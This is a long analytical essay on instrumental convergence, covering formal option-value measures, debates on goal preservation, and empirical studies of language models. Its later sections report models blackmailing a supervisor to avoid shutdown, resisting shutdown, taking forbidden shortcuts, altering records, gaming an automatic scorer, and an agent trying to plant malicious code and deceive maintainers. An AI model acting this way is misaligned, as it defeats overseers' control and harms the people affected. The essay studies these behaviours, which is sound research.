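The agent pays to wait because it expects to learn which of its three functions is right. If it only averaged the functions and never learned more, it would assign 1/3 to every outcome, so it would gain nothing by waiting and wouldn't pay to do so. The agent that expects to learn values waiting at $\mathbb{E}[\max_o u(o)] = 1$ and choosing now at $\max_o \mathbb{E}[u(o)] = 1/3$, while the agent that only averages values both at 1/3.

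| How the agent handles its three functions | Most it will pay to wait |
|---|---|
| Expects to discover which one is its own | 2/3 |
| Averages them permanently | Nothing |
| Acts only on unanimous recommendations | No prediction at any positive price below 1 |
| Picks the option with the highest worst score | Anything below 1 |

POWER also averages maximums, taking the best attainable value under each of many reward functions. It therefore suits an agent that will learn its goal before it has to choose, or one whose designers will give it a goal later. It is less clearly relevant to an agent whose goal will never become definite.

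Even when waiting carries no penalty, whether all the functions favor it depends on how the agent expects to choose later, because keeping an outcome available doesn't help if the agent won't choose it. If the agent will pick one of the three outcomes at random, the first function gives waiting a value of only 1/3 and ranks settling higher.

### Preference for flexibility

The economist David Kreps studied the reverse problem in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He asked what we can infer about an agent's tastes from its choices among menus.

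A menu is a set of outcomes from which the agent will later choose one. A diner who knows she wants fish should be indifferent between a restaurant that serves only fish and one that serves fish and steak. If she strictly prefers the restaurant with both dishes to one that serves only fish and to one that serves only steak, no single ranking of the dishes can explain her preference.

Kreps assumed that the agent can rank all the menus, and that its ranking meets two conditions. Adding items to a menu never makes it worse. And if adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them still doesn't help when the menu also contains other things. So if steak adds nothing to a menu of fish, it adds nothing to a menu of fish and pasta. He proved that the agent then ranks menus as if it were unsure of its future tastes. There is a set of possible tastes $s$, each with a utility function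 $U(x,s)$, such that the agent prefers menus with a higher value of

$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} U(x,s).$$

With the three functions from the last example, a menu of one outcome scores 1, a menu of two scores 2 and the full menu scores 3. The agent is indifferent among the outcomes when it can have only one, but it has a definite ranking of menus. We can predict that it will choose the larger menu even though we can't predict from its ranking of single outcomes which one it will finally pick.

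Kreps assumed that larger menus are never worse, so the theorem doesn't show that every agent without a definite goal will behave like this. The tastes in the formula also needn't correspond to anything the agent believes about itself. We can't recover how likely each taste is from the agent's ranking of menus, because doubling a taste's probability and halving its utilities leaves the ranking unchanged.

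The assumption about larger menus can fail for ordinary reasons. Gallow points out that a larger menu takes more deliberation, so it isn't irrational to want a curated list. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment and damage relationships. As in the waiting example, even a small drawback to having more options can remove unanimity.

### Empowerment

Some researchers have built agents that keep their options open without any further goal. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, the measure that ranked $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ equally in the small environment. In its general form, it is the greatest amount of information that an agent's next $n$ actions could carry about what its sensors will register afterwards. In a world where the sensors show the full state, we can write it as

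$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits, and the agent starts from state $s$.

On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions has five possible positions after one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Beside a wall it has four possible positions, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After five steps on the open grid it could be in any of 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is about 5.9 bits.

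Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid that contained a box. When the agent could push the box and sense the box's position, its empowerment was highest near the box, even without a reward for moving it. When the box was fixed in place, it was only an obstacle, and empowerment was lower nearby.

Empowerment measures only the variation in outcomes that the agent controls. If a machine moves the agent into one of eight rooms at random, regardless of what the agent does, there are eight possible outcomes but the agent's empowerment is zero.

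Turner and colleagues compared empowerment with POWER and argued that empowerment can miss how present choices affect later ones. For example, empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps, $n$, is odd or even. Suppose an agent in a hallway can enter any of three rooms, but each room leads only back to the hallway. After an odd number of steps the agent could be in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. After an even number it must be in the hallway, so its empowerment is zero. POWER doesn't alternate this way because it includes rewards from every step. With uniform random rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, POWER in the hallway is about 0.63.

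Empowerment also doesn't measure whether an agent can make successive choices independently. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors. In the first building, each corridor leads to its own final room, and in the second, either corridor leads to either room. In both buildings, the agent has two possible positions after any given number of steps, so its empowerment is the same. But in the second building it can choose the better corridor and then the better room. With uniform random rewards and $\gamma = 0.5$, its POWER before it chooses a corridor is about 0.67 in the second building and 0.62 in the first.

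We can calculate empowerment from the environment alone, but to calculate POWER we also have to choose a distribution over goals.

### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They defined a force that pushes a system toward states from which a wider range of future paths is available. If $S_c(X,\tau)$ is the entropy of the paths a system could follow from state $X$ over a time $\tau$, the force is

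$$F(X_0) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0},$$

where $T_c$ sets its strength. In one simulation, the force swung a hanging pole upright on a moving cart and kept it balanced there. The pole can reach more different positions from the top than from the bottom, so balancing it keeps more futures available. Nothing in the formula mentions balance.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the idea as basically an argument from ignorance. We assume we know nothing about which available path an agent will take, so we give every path equal probability. If one branch leads to a single final option and another leads to nine, we therefore expect the agent to take the second branch 90 percent of the time.

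Counting rearrangements of an agent's rewards gave the same figure, but that count treated every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, while this one treats every path as equally likely. This method can be used for prediction even if the agent has no goal, as long as there is some reason to think the agent is as likely to take one path as another.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, also disputed the physics. He argued that in a discrete-time model the force is zero if random disturbances are the same in every state. For example, a walker in an endless corridor who steps left or right has four possible two-step paths wherever he starts, so nothing pushes him either way. In a corridor of five cells, the available randomness varies from place to place. He has four such paths from the middle but only two from either end, so there is an entropic push toward the middle. Kappen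 added that the continuous-time version is incomplete, because the entropy depends on a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify.

### Maximum occupancy

The *maximum occupancy principle* goes further and makes variety the purpose of behavior. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as they can. The agent maximizes

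$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \ln\!\Big(\pi(a_t\mid s_t)^{\alpha}\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)^{\beta}\Big)\right].$$

The first factor is the probability of the agent's action, and the second is the probability of the state that follows. The agent gets a higher score for less likely actions and states, so it does best when it can keep varying what it does. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much it values variety in its actions and in the resulting states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this kind of entropy is the only measure of occupancy that satisfies additivity and some other intuitive conditions.

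In one experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent controls a cart with a pole on top, and the run ends if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. An agent with an ordinary reward for balancing keeps the pole nearly still. The occupancy agent also keeps the pole up, but swings it through a wide range of angles, which they call "dancing". Other experiments produced hide-and-seek and a basic form of altruism.

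These agents avoid absorbing states because, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains, they can't generate any more path entropy once they enter one. A small example shows how strong this tendency can be. Suppose a robot has five buttons. Four have different harmless effects and leave it running, while the fifth switches it off permanently, after which it can do only one thing, namely nothing. Set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The value $V$ of being on satisfies

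$$V = \ln\!\left(4e^{\gamma V}+1\right),$$

and the robot presses the off button with probability $e^{-V}$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0$, it presses all five buttons equally often, so the probability is 20 percent. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the probability is 5.6 percent, and with $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about one in a million.

So at $\gamma = 0.9$ we can predict with 99.9 percent confidence that the robot will still be on after a thousand steps. But its behavior is otherwise as random as possible, so we have only a one-in-four chance of guessing which button it will press next.

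The prediction depends on how we describe shutdown, as it did with the robot whose button presses went into a log. If we say that the switched-off robot can still press all five buttons, though with no effect, it has as many possible actions after shutdown as before. We would then predict that it presses the off button 20 percent of the time, however patient it is.

### Whether keeping options open is now the goal

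*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes maximum occupancy as an inversion of the usual view that curiosity evolved because it helps animals get rewards. On the occupancy view, food and other rewards are means of staying alive to explore, so exploration, usually an instrumental goal, becomes the terminal one.

Such an agent has a crisp terminal goal by the definition used so far, because the formula gives a definite value to each way the agent could behave. The goal doesn't include food, balance or any other particular outcome. The same is true of an agent built to maximize empowerment. Although these systems show that a single goal can produce many familiar instrumental behaviors, they aren't evidence that an agent without a definite goal would produce them.

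We can tell whether an agent values options for themselves by looking at when it uses them. An agent on the turnpike accumulates A only until it is time to convert, just as someone who saves for a house eventually buys one, and then has less money and fewer choices. An agent that values options for themselves has no reason to make such a purchase.

That can be a practical problem if designers reward an agent for staying flexible as well as for achieving some other goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix terminal goals with instrumental ones, because people's beliefs about how to achieve a goal affect the rewards they specify. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for handing over a parcel, which ends its job, and a bonus of 0.02 for every step on which it could still go anywhere. With a discount factor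 of $\gamma = 0.99$, driving around forever is worth $0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$, so the robot never delivers the parcel. Any bonus above 0.01 makes endless driving better than delivery, and a bonus that small is easy for a designer to overlook.

### A mind with only instrumental goals

*Instrumental goals are a different and friendlier kind of thing than terminal goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes a different proposal, which keeps instrumental goals without making one of them terminal. It starts with someone who only wants to bake a chocolate cake. He doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But he has no cocoa powder, so he has to go and get some, and if he melts the oven or smashes the eggs while getting it, he can't bake the cake.

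Fetching cocoa therefore comes with implicit limits, since the baker mustn't make his other subgoals much harder. The limits extend further in a restaurant, where a chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and so avoids wasting ingredients that many dishes might need. She also puts the eggs back where the other chefs can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish, so she has a reason to keep them available to the other chefs rather than take them all.

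Wentworth and Lorell think this looks like *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it and doesn't get in their way. They suggest that we might build a mind with no terminal goal, only instrumental goals like the chef's goal of baking a cake for the restaurant. Such a system would avoid interfering with whatever serves a wide range of goals, so it would usually avoid interfering with people's goals too. It would also try to be predictable and to make information about its actions easy to find. They describe this as a research direction and say that someone still has to work out the exact implicit limits.

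Critics in the online discussion objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Two agents that know they share a goal will coordinate, and explaining this requires no special theory of instrumental goals. The chef has no such reason to be considerate to a taxi driver in another city, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Her care for the kitchen also does little to make it comfortable for cockroaches.

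One critic predicted that a system without terminal goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything. Wentworth replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other subgoals, and that it would leave the batteries and robots available for others to use. The critic asked whether a person could really take matter or energy that the system was already using, and why the system wouldn't learn to guard it.

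Scarcity makes this a serious difficulty. Suppose the kitchen has twelve eggs, and one chef needs three for a cake while another needs ten for omelettes. Whoever goes first makes the other's job harder. A system that may never make any subgoal harder can't use the eggs at all, and one that may make a subgoal slightly harder needs a way to weigh cakes against omelettes. The chefs can ask which dish is better for business, but a system with no terminal goal has no such standard. This is the price-of-waiting problem again. Keeping a resource available can serve many goals when waiting has no downside, but who should use it up depends on the goal.

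A participant in the discussion suggested that the system could respect something like property rights and pay for what it used, since under standard economic assumptions an efficient division of scarce resources corresponds to a set of prices. But there are many efficient divisions, some very unequal, and the prices depend on who owns what at the start. Wentworth suggested that many different top-level goals might lead to similar ways of dividing property rights. That would supply the missing standard, but nobody in the discussion showed that it is true.

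Another objection concerns how agents protect their larger plans. A paperclip maker can check whether each factory design will lead to more paperclips. A system without a final goal has no such test, so it would need general rules, such as preferring local and reversible changes. The critic who raised this objection thought strict rules of this kind would probably paralyze the system, whereas an ordinary corrigible assistant can ask the person it works for. Even good plans sometimes need exceptions to such rules, as when a restaurant closes for renovation and all its chefs stop cooking there for a month.

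The proposal also depends on the other agents being mostly cooperative. In policing or war, each side succeeds by making the other side's goals harder to achieve, so a system that avoided doing this could hardly take part.

### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

An agent whose goals can change may have a reason to stop them from changing. Bostrom and Omohundro thought that it usually does, because a future self with the same goals will work toward them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

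They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence uses only means-rationality, since the case is supposed to apply to agents with any ends at all. They argue that an agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it *has*. While the agent still has its goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and once it gives the goal up, the failure no longer concerns one of its goals. So, they conclude, giving up the goal is never instrumentally irrational.

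In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody had offered her any cake on Monday, when she still had the goal.

Southan claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be rational. He doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

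Critics reply that the agent makes its mistake earlier, when it decides to let the goal go. One critic adapts another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall, but she is passing up something she needs to do to get one. The critic argues that she is therefore irrational on the first day, whatever she wants on the second.

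Southan and colleagues anticipate this, calling it the "delay objection". They agree that Marian would normally be irrational to get rid of a means she will need later, such as her paintbrush. But they think the goal itself is an exception, because if she loses it, she no longer has the goal when it goes unachieved. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, rather than in failing at the end, so someone who throws away her only parachute acts irrationally before she hits the ground.

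Part of the disagreement is about what the rule for means and ends requires. On a *narrow-scope* reading, if Marian has an end, she must take the necessary means. On a *wide-scope* reading, she must not have the end without taking the means, so she can also comply by giving up the end. The wide-scope reading makes Marian easier to defend if she drops the goal, but not if she keeps it all day and deliberately ignores the button, because the rule forbids that combination.

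Other critics think the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it will make 10 today whatever it decides about its goal. Tomorrow it will make 10 more if it keeps that goal, or 10 cakes if it has switched to the goal of making cakes. If it has switched to the goal of collecting grains of sand, it will collect 1,000.

| How the machine scores its future | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Switch to sand |
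|---|---|---|---|
| By today's goal, over both days | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| By today's goal, today only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each day by that day's goal | 20 | 20 | 1,010 |

The first machine has a clear reason to keep its goal. The second is indifferent because it doesn't look ahead. The third has a reason to adopt whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter reached similar conclusions in work cited by a participant in the online discussion. They concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

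Southan denies that his argument assumes either of the other two methods. He suggests that an agent might use its present goal to evaluate the whole future and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens. On this view, having a goal is more like belonging to a club, whose rules bind a person only while she is a member, than like wishing for the wall to be blue. Some commenters doubted that this counts as having a goal, because an agent that wants something normally wants it to happen even if the agent later stops wanting it.

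The theorems about resources and power use the first method, in which each agent judges every future by one fixed function. Such an agent will therefore keep its goal unless changing it brings some compensating advantage. Southan has a point if Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover every rational agent, including those whose goals work like club memberships. He also accepts that there could be other reasons to expect an AI system to keep its goals, for instance if training tends to produce systems that care about their goals as people care about their deepest values.

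Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely than not to keep them in a simple two-step choice. This result also relies on the first method, since his agent judges every possible future by its present desires. It is compatible with the timing problem, which is about whether agents are required to keep their desires rather than how often they do.

Gallow also describes a case in which an agent can achieve its goal only by giving it up. The agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right button makes it want to press the left one again. If it alternates between them for ten turns, it presses the left button five times, whereas if it avoids the left button to protect its goal, it never presses it.

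An agent with several utility functions keeps its goals by staying undecided. Suppose the agent with three favorite outcomes could rewrite itself to keep only the first function. It would then choose the first outcome, so the rewrite has the same result as settling on that outcome now. If we again score each option by the best outcome it leaves available, and staying undecided has no drawback, then staying undecided scores at least as high as the rewrite on all three functions. But if staying undecided has any drawback, the rewrite scores higher on the first function and not on the other two. We can't predict from the three functions alone whether such an agent will protect its indecision or get rid of it.

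## What trained AI systems do when their goals are varied

Language models are convenient for testing instrumental convergence because we can give them a new goal with every prompt. They may also have no lasting goals of their own, in which case they resemble the agents with indeterminate goals.

To test the thesis, researchers can put the same model in the same situation many times, change only its goal, and count how often it uses a particular means, such as preventing its own shutdown. If the thesis is right, the model should use that means under most of the goals. If the behavior is also crisp, the model should do so in nearly every run.

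The experiment needs some runs in which the instrumental behavior doesn't help the system reach its goal. Suppose an office assistant avoids shutdown whether we ask it to translate letters, sort invoices or plan a trip. It may have worked out that it can't finish any of these jobs once it is off, or it may resist shutdown whatever its job is. To tell which, we could ask it to save electricity overnight, or shut it down only after it has finished its job. If it was staying on only to do its job, it will stop resisting in these runs.

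Showing that a behavior is crisp also takes many runs. To be 95 percent confident that a model does something at least 99 percent of the time, we need about 300 runs without an exception.

### Blackmail with and without a goal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, varied both the assigned goal and the threat of replacement in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In its best-known scenario, a model reads a fictional company's emails, from which it can infer that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

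Anthropic tested 16 models (Simon Willison). According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic designed the scenarios to make harmful behavior the only way for the model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal, so these rates don't measure how often models would choose blackmail over a harmless alternative.

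When Anthropic removed the explicit goal and left only the threat of replacement, most models still used blackmail. In this version, the emails said that the replacement would have the same goals. An instrumental explanation doesn't easily account for this result, because an agent has less reason to preserve itself if a successor will pursue the same goals. Some models doubted what the emails said about the successor, which would give them an instrumental reason to preserve themselves. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or made up ethical rules that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

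heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation. Anthropic says that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas was enough to reduce the rate of such misbehavior to zero. The training changed whether the model would use blackmail, even though blackmail remained just as useful for avoiding replacement.

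A model that rarely misbehaves in one scenario may do so more often in others. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail study describes agents that altered records or hid a code change in other simulated workplaces.

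### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave thirteen models a list of math problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

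Asking the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Also telling Grok 4 that this request took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent.

Thorstad doesn't find the original rates of resistance surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no indication that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also points out that, once the models were told to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. The task was always to solve math problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether other goals would have the same effect.

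Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with a stricter standard. A model complied only if it responded to the warning by immediately asking for the next problem. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut it down | 7% |
| The same, with an instruction in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
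| The same, with shutdown taking priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a newer model replacing it after shutdown | 100% |
| Shutdown will come only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

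The model complied in all 1,000 runs, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that it complies more than 99.7 percent of the time. Accepting shutdown is therefore the crispest behavior in these experiments, and a clear instruction is enough to produce it.

In an online discussion of the result, one participant argued that the original resistance was still instrumental convergence. In this account, the model inferred that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and resisted unless it gave higher priority to another instruction. It didn't need a goal that lasted from one session to the next, because it could infer each time that staying on would help with its current task. If so, a system could repeatedly seek the same means without a stable terminal goal.

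One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a goal the model takes from its prompt is importantly different from one it brings to every prompt. If designers can set the goal for each session, they can also set limits that take priority over it. The two sides disagreed more about how worrying the behavior was than about its cause. A member of the Palisade team also attributed the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks.

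The last version in the table is the closest to the control we need, because staying on no longer helped with the task. But it also removed the conflict between two instructions, so the result could be explained by either instrumental reasoning or confusion about what the user wanted.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) distinguishes whether a means is useful from whether an agent has permission to use it. Each of its seven realistic computer tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent must keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it must finish some analyses before its machine shuts down, and could interfere with the shutdown controls.

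They tested ten models on eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rate depended on the version, with 210 runs of each:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
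| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route fails | 37 | 17.6% |

The two versions that allow the shortcut differ only in whether it helps. Seventeen agents took it when it helped, and only one did when it didn't, which is good evidence that the models respond to usefulness. But telling them that success was critical made no difference. We would expect an agent that weighs success against the rules to break the rules more often when success matters more.

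Unclear instructions can't explain all the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 runs and judged that in 83 the agent was using the shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of those, it had opened a document stating the relevant limits before it acted, and in 74 it had tried the official route first.

Even when the shortcut was the only way to succeed, agents took it less than a fifth of the time. Which model was involved predicted this better than whether the shortcut was useful. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which an agent took the shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When GPT-5.5 couldn't cover the budget shortfall through the official route, it reported the problem and left the task unfinished.

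The seven tasks have different objectives, but they also have different settings and shortcuts. The study therefore varies how useful the shortcut is within a task, rather than varying the goal in a fixed situation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such evidence doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals.

### How prompts and training change the rates

The InstrumentalEval benchmark tests language models on 76 written scenarios covering six kinds of behavior, including avoiding shutdown, copying themselves and deceiving people. Another AI model judges whether each response shows the behavior. The benchmark measures what models write, which may differ from what they would do with real tools.

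A short addition to the prompt can greatly change how often a model shows instrumental behavior. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added one of two endings to every scenario. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and to accept being overridden. For a version of Qwen3-30B trained to follow instructions, the rate of instrumental behavior was 82 percent with the first ending and 3 percent with the second. For the version without this training, the rates were 60 and 25 percent.

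The first ending is close to an instruction to use the convergent means. So the experiment shows that models follow instructions about means, and that they do so more after being trained to follow instructions. It doesn't show whether they would choose the same means if given only a goal. Part of the drop also came from refusals, since the model refused for safety reasons in 13 percent of cases with the first ending and 20 percent with the second.

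*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same 76 scenarios to test OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model with published copies from many stages of its training. After learning from example answers, the model showed instrumental behavior in 25 percent of its responses. Training on preferred answers raised this to 38 percent. The developers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions to problems that a program could check. The rate reached 46 percent at step 200 and fell to 12 percent by the end.

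The rate should have kept rising if rewarding a model for achieving objectives always made it more inclined to use convergent means. But the evidence is limited. Two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of responses at the peak, compared with 88 percent at the end. The paper also gives different p-values for the overall decline in its summary and its main text, although all are below 0.05. In preliminary results, a larger model in the same family showed a decline of about the same size, from 36 percent after learning from example answers to 22 percent at the end.

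### Systematic and inconsistent errors

These changes in behavior raise the question of whether models pursue stable goals at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when an archer's arrows all land to the left of the target, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. The errors of an agent that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be mostly bias, while those of an agent that made a different mistake each time would be mostly variance.

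Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

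The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.02, and a larger one has 0.01 for each. The total error falls from 0.11 to 0.02, but error-incoherence rises from 18 to 50 percent.

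The results therefore give some reason to doubt that stronger optimization always makes behavior more consistent, but they mostly concern tasks with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues say that bias is hard to define for open-ended questions, and that a badly chosen training objective could still produce systematic errors. Inconsistent outcomes also don't rule out consistent means, since an agent might aim at something different in every run and still keep itself switched on each time.

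### Two incidents in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a computer security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks, which the test's developers had not intended.

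METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents mainly tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had many different tasks, but knowing how to fool the scorer would have helped with nearly all of them, so information about the scorer was a convergent instrumental goal.

The incident is still a weak test of the general thesis. The agents were all trying to get a passing score from the same scorer, so their goals differed less than their tasks did. They also read one another's messages, so we can't treat their choices as 700 independent results. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that one internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part in the discussion.

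Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is the opposite of self-preservation and gave up any chance of completing their own tasks. Some of the agents that took such risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose.

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident during security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models that had been deliberately given internet access and lacked some of their usual safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer stopped it, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

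| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI attributes the behavior to the agents' persistence on a hard task, which setup errors sometimes made harder, and to the lack of an explicit ban. It notes that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. The agents also may not always have known that they were affecting the real world. The incident shows that capable agents sometimes use harmful means, but we can't learn from it how this depends on their goals, because all of them had essentially the same kind of goal.

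### Separating the explanations

We can explain these results in at least four ways. The model may reason that a means will help with its goal, imitate behavior in its training text, repeat a habit that training rewarded, or misunderstand what the user wants. Here is roughly what each explanation predicts on its own:

| Change to the experiment | Instrumental reasoning | Imitation | Rewarded habit | Unclear instructions |
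|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new goal, and the means still helps | Behavior continues | Continues if the story is similar | Continues | Continues if the wording is as unclear |
| The means no longer helps | Stops | Continues | Continues at first | Stops if this also removes the confusion |
| The same problem in an unfamiliar setting | Continues | Weakens | Weakens | Continues |
| A clear order of priority | Stops if the model values obedience more | Changes little | Changes little | Stops |

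The best evidence for instrumental reasoning is that agents almost never took a permitted shortcut when it didn't help. The blackmail results fit this explanation less well, because most models still blackmailed when they had no explicit goal, even when, according to the emails, their successor would have the same aims.

Imitation could explain this. In a statement quoted by heise online, Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Saving another model needn't help with the task, so an instrumental explanation is less natural here. Researchers could test for imitation by keeping the incentives of the blackmail scenario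 but replacing the threatened AI and the secret affair with something that rarely appears in fiction.

Some evidence also points to rewarded habits. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, according to a company presentation cited by Greenblatt. If the agents that did this earned higher scores, training would have strengthened the habit, but the independent investigation didn't cover that period. Researchers could check by taking copies of the model from before and after the boards appeared and comparing how they behave on a task where communicating doesn't help.

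Unclear instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown, but not the cases where agents read a rule and then broke it. More than one explanation may be right. For example, a model might learn about blackmail from fiction, become more persistent through training, and use blackmail only when it sees a benefit.

Prompts are also a limited way to vary goals because they change a model's instructions but not what it learned in training. If a model avoids shutdown under fifty different prompts, the cause might be a single learned concern with finishing tasks, rather than fifty goals that all favor staying on. A more informative experiment would train copies of one model toward different goals and then put them all in the same situation without telling them what to pursue. Researchers would have to check that the copies had learned different goals, which Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes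 by treating the learned goal as a random draw.

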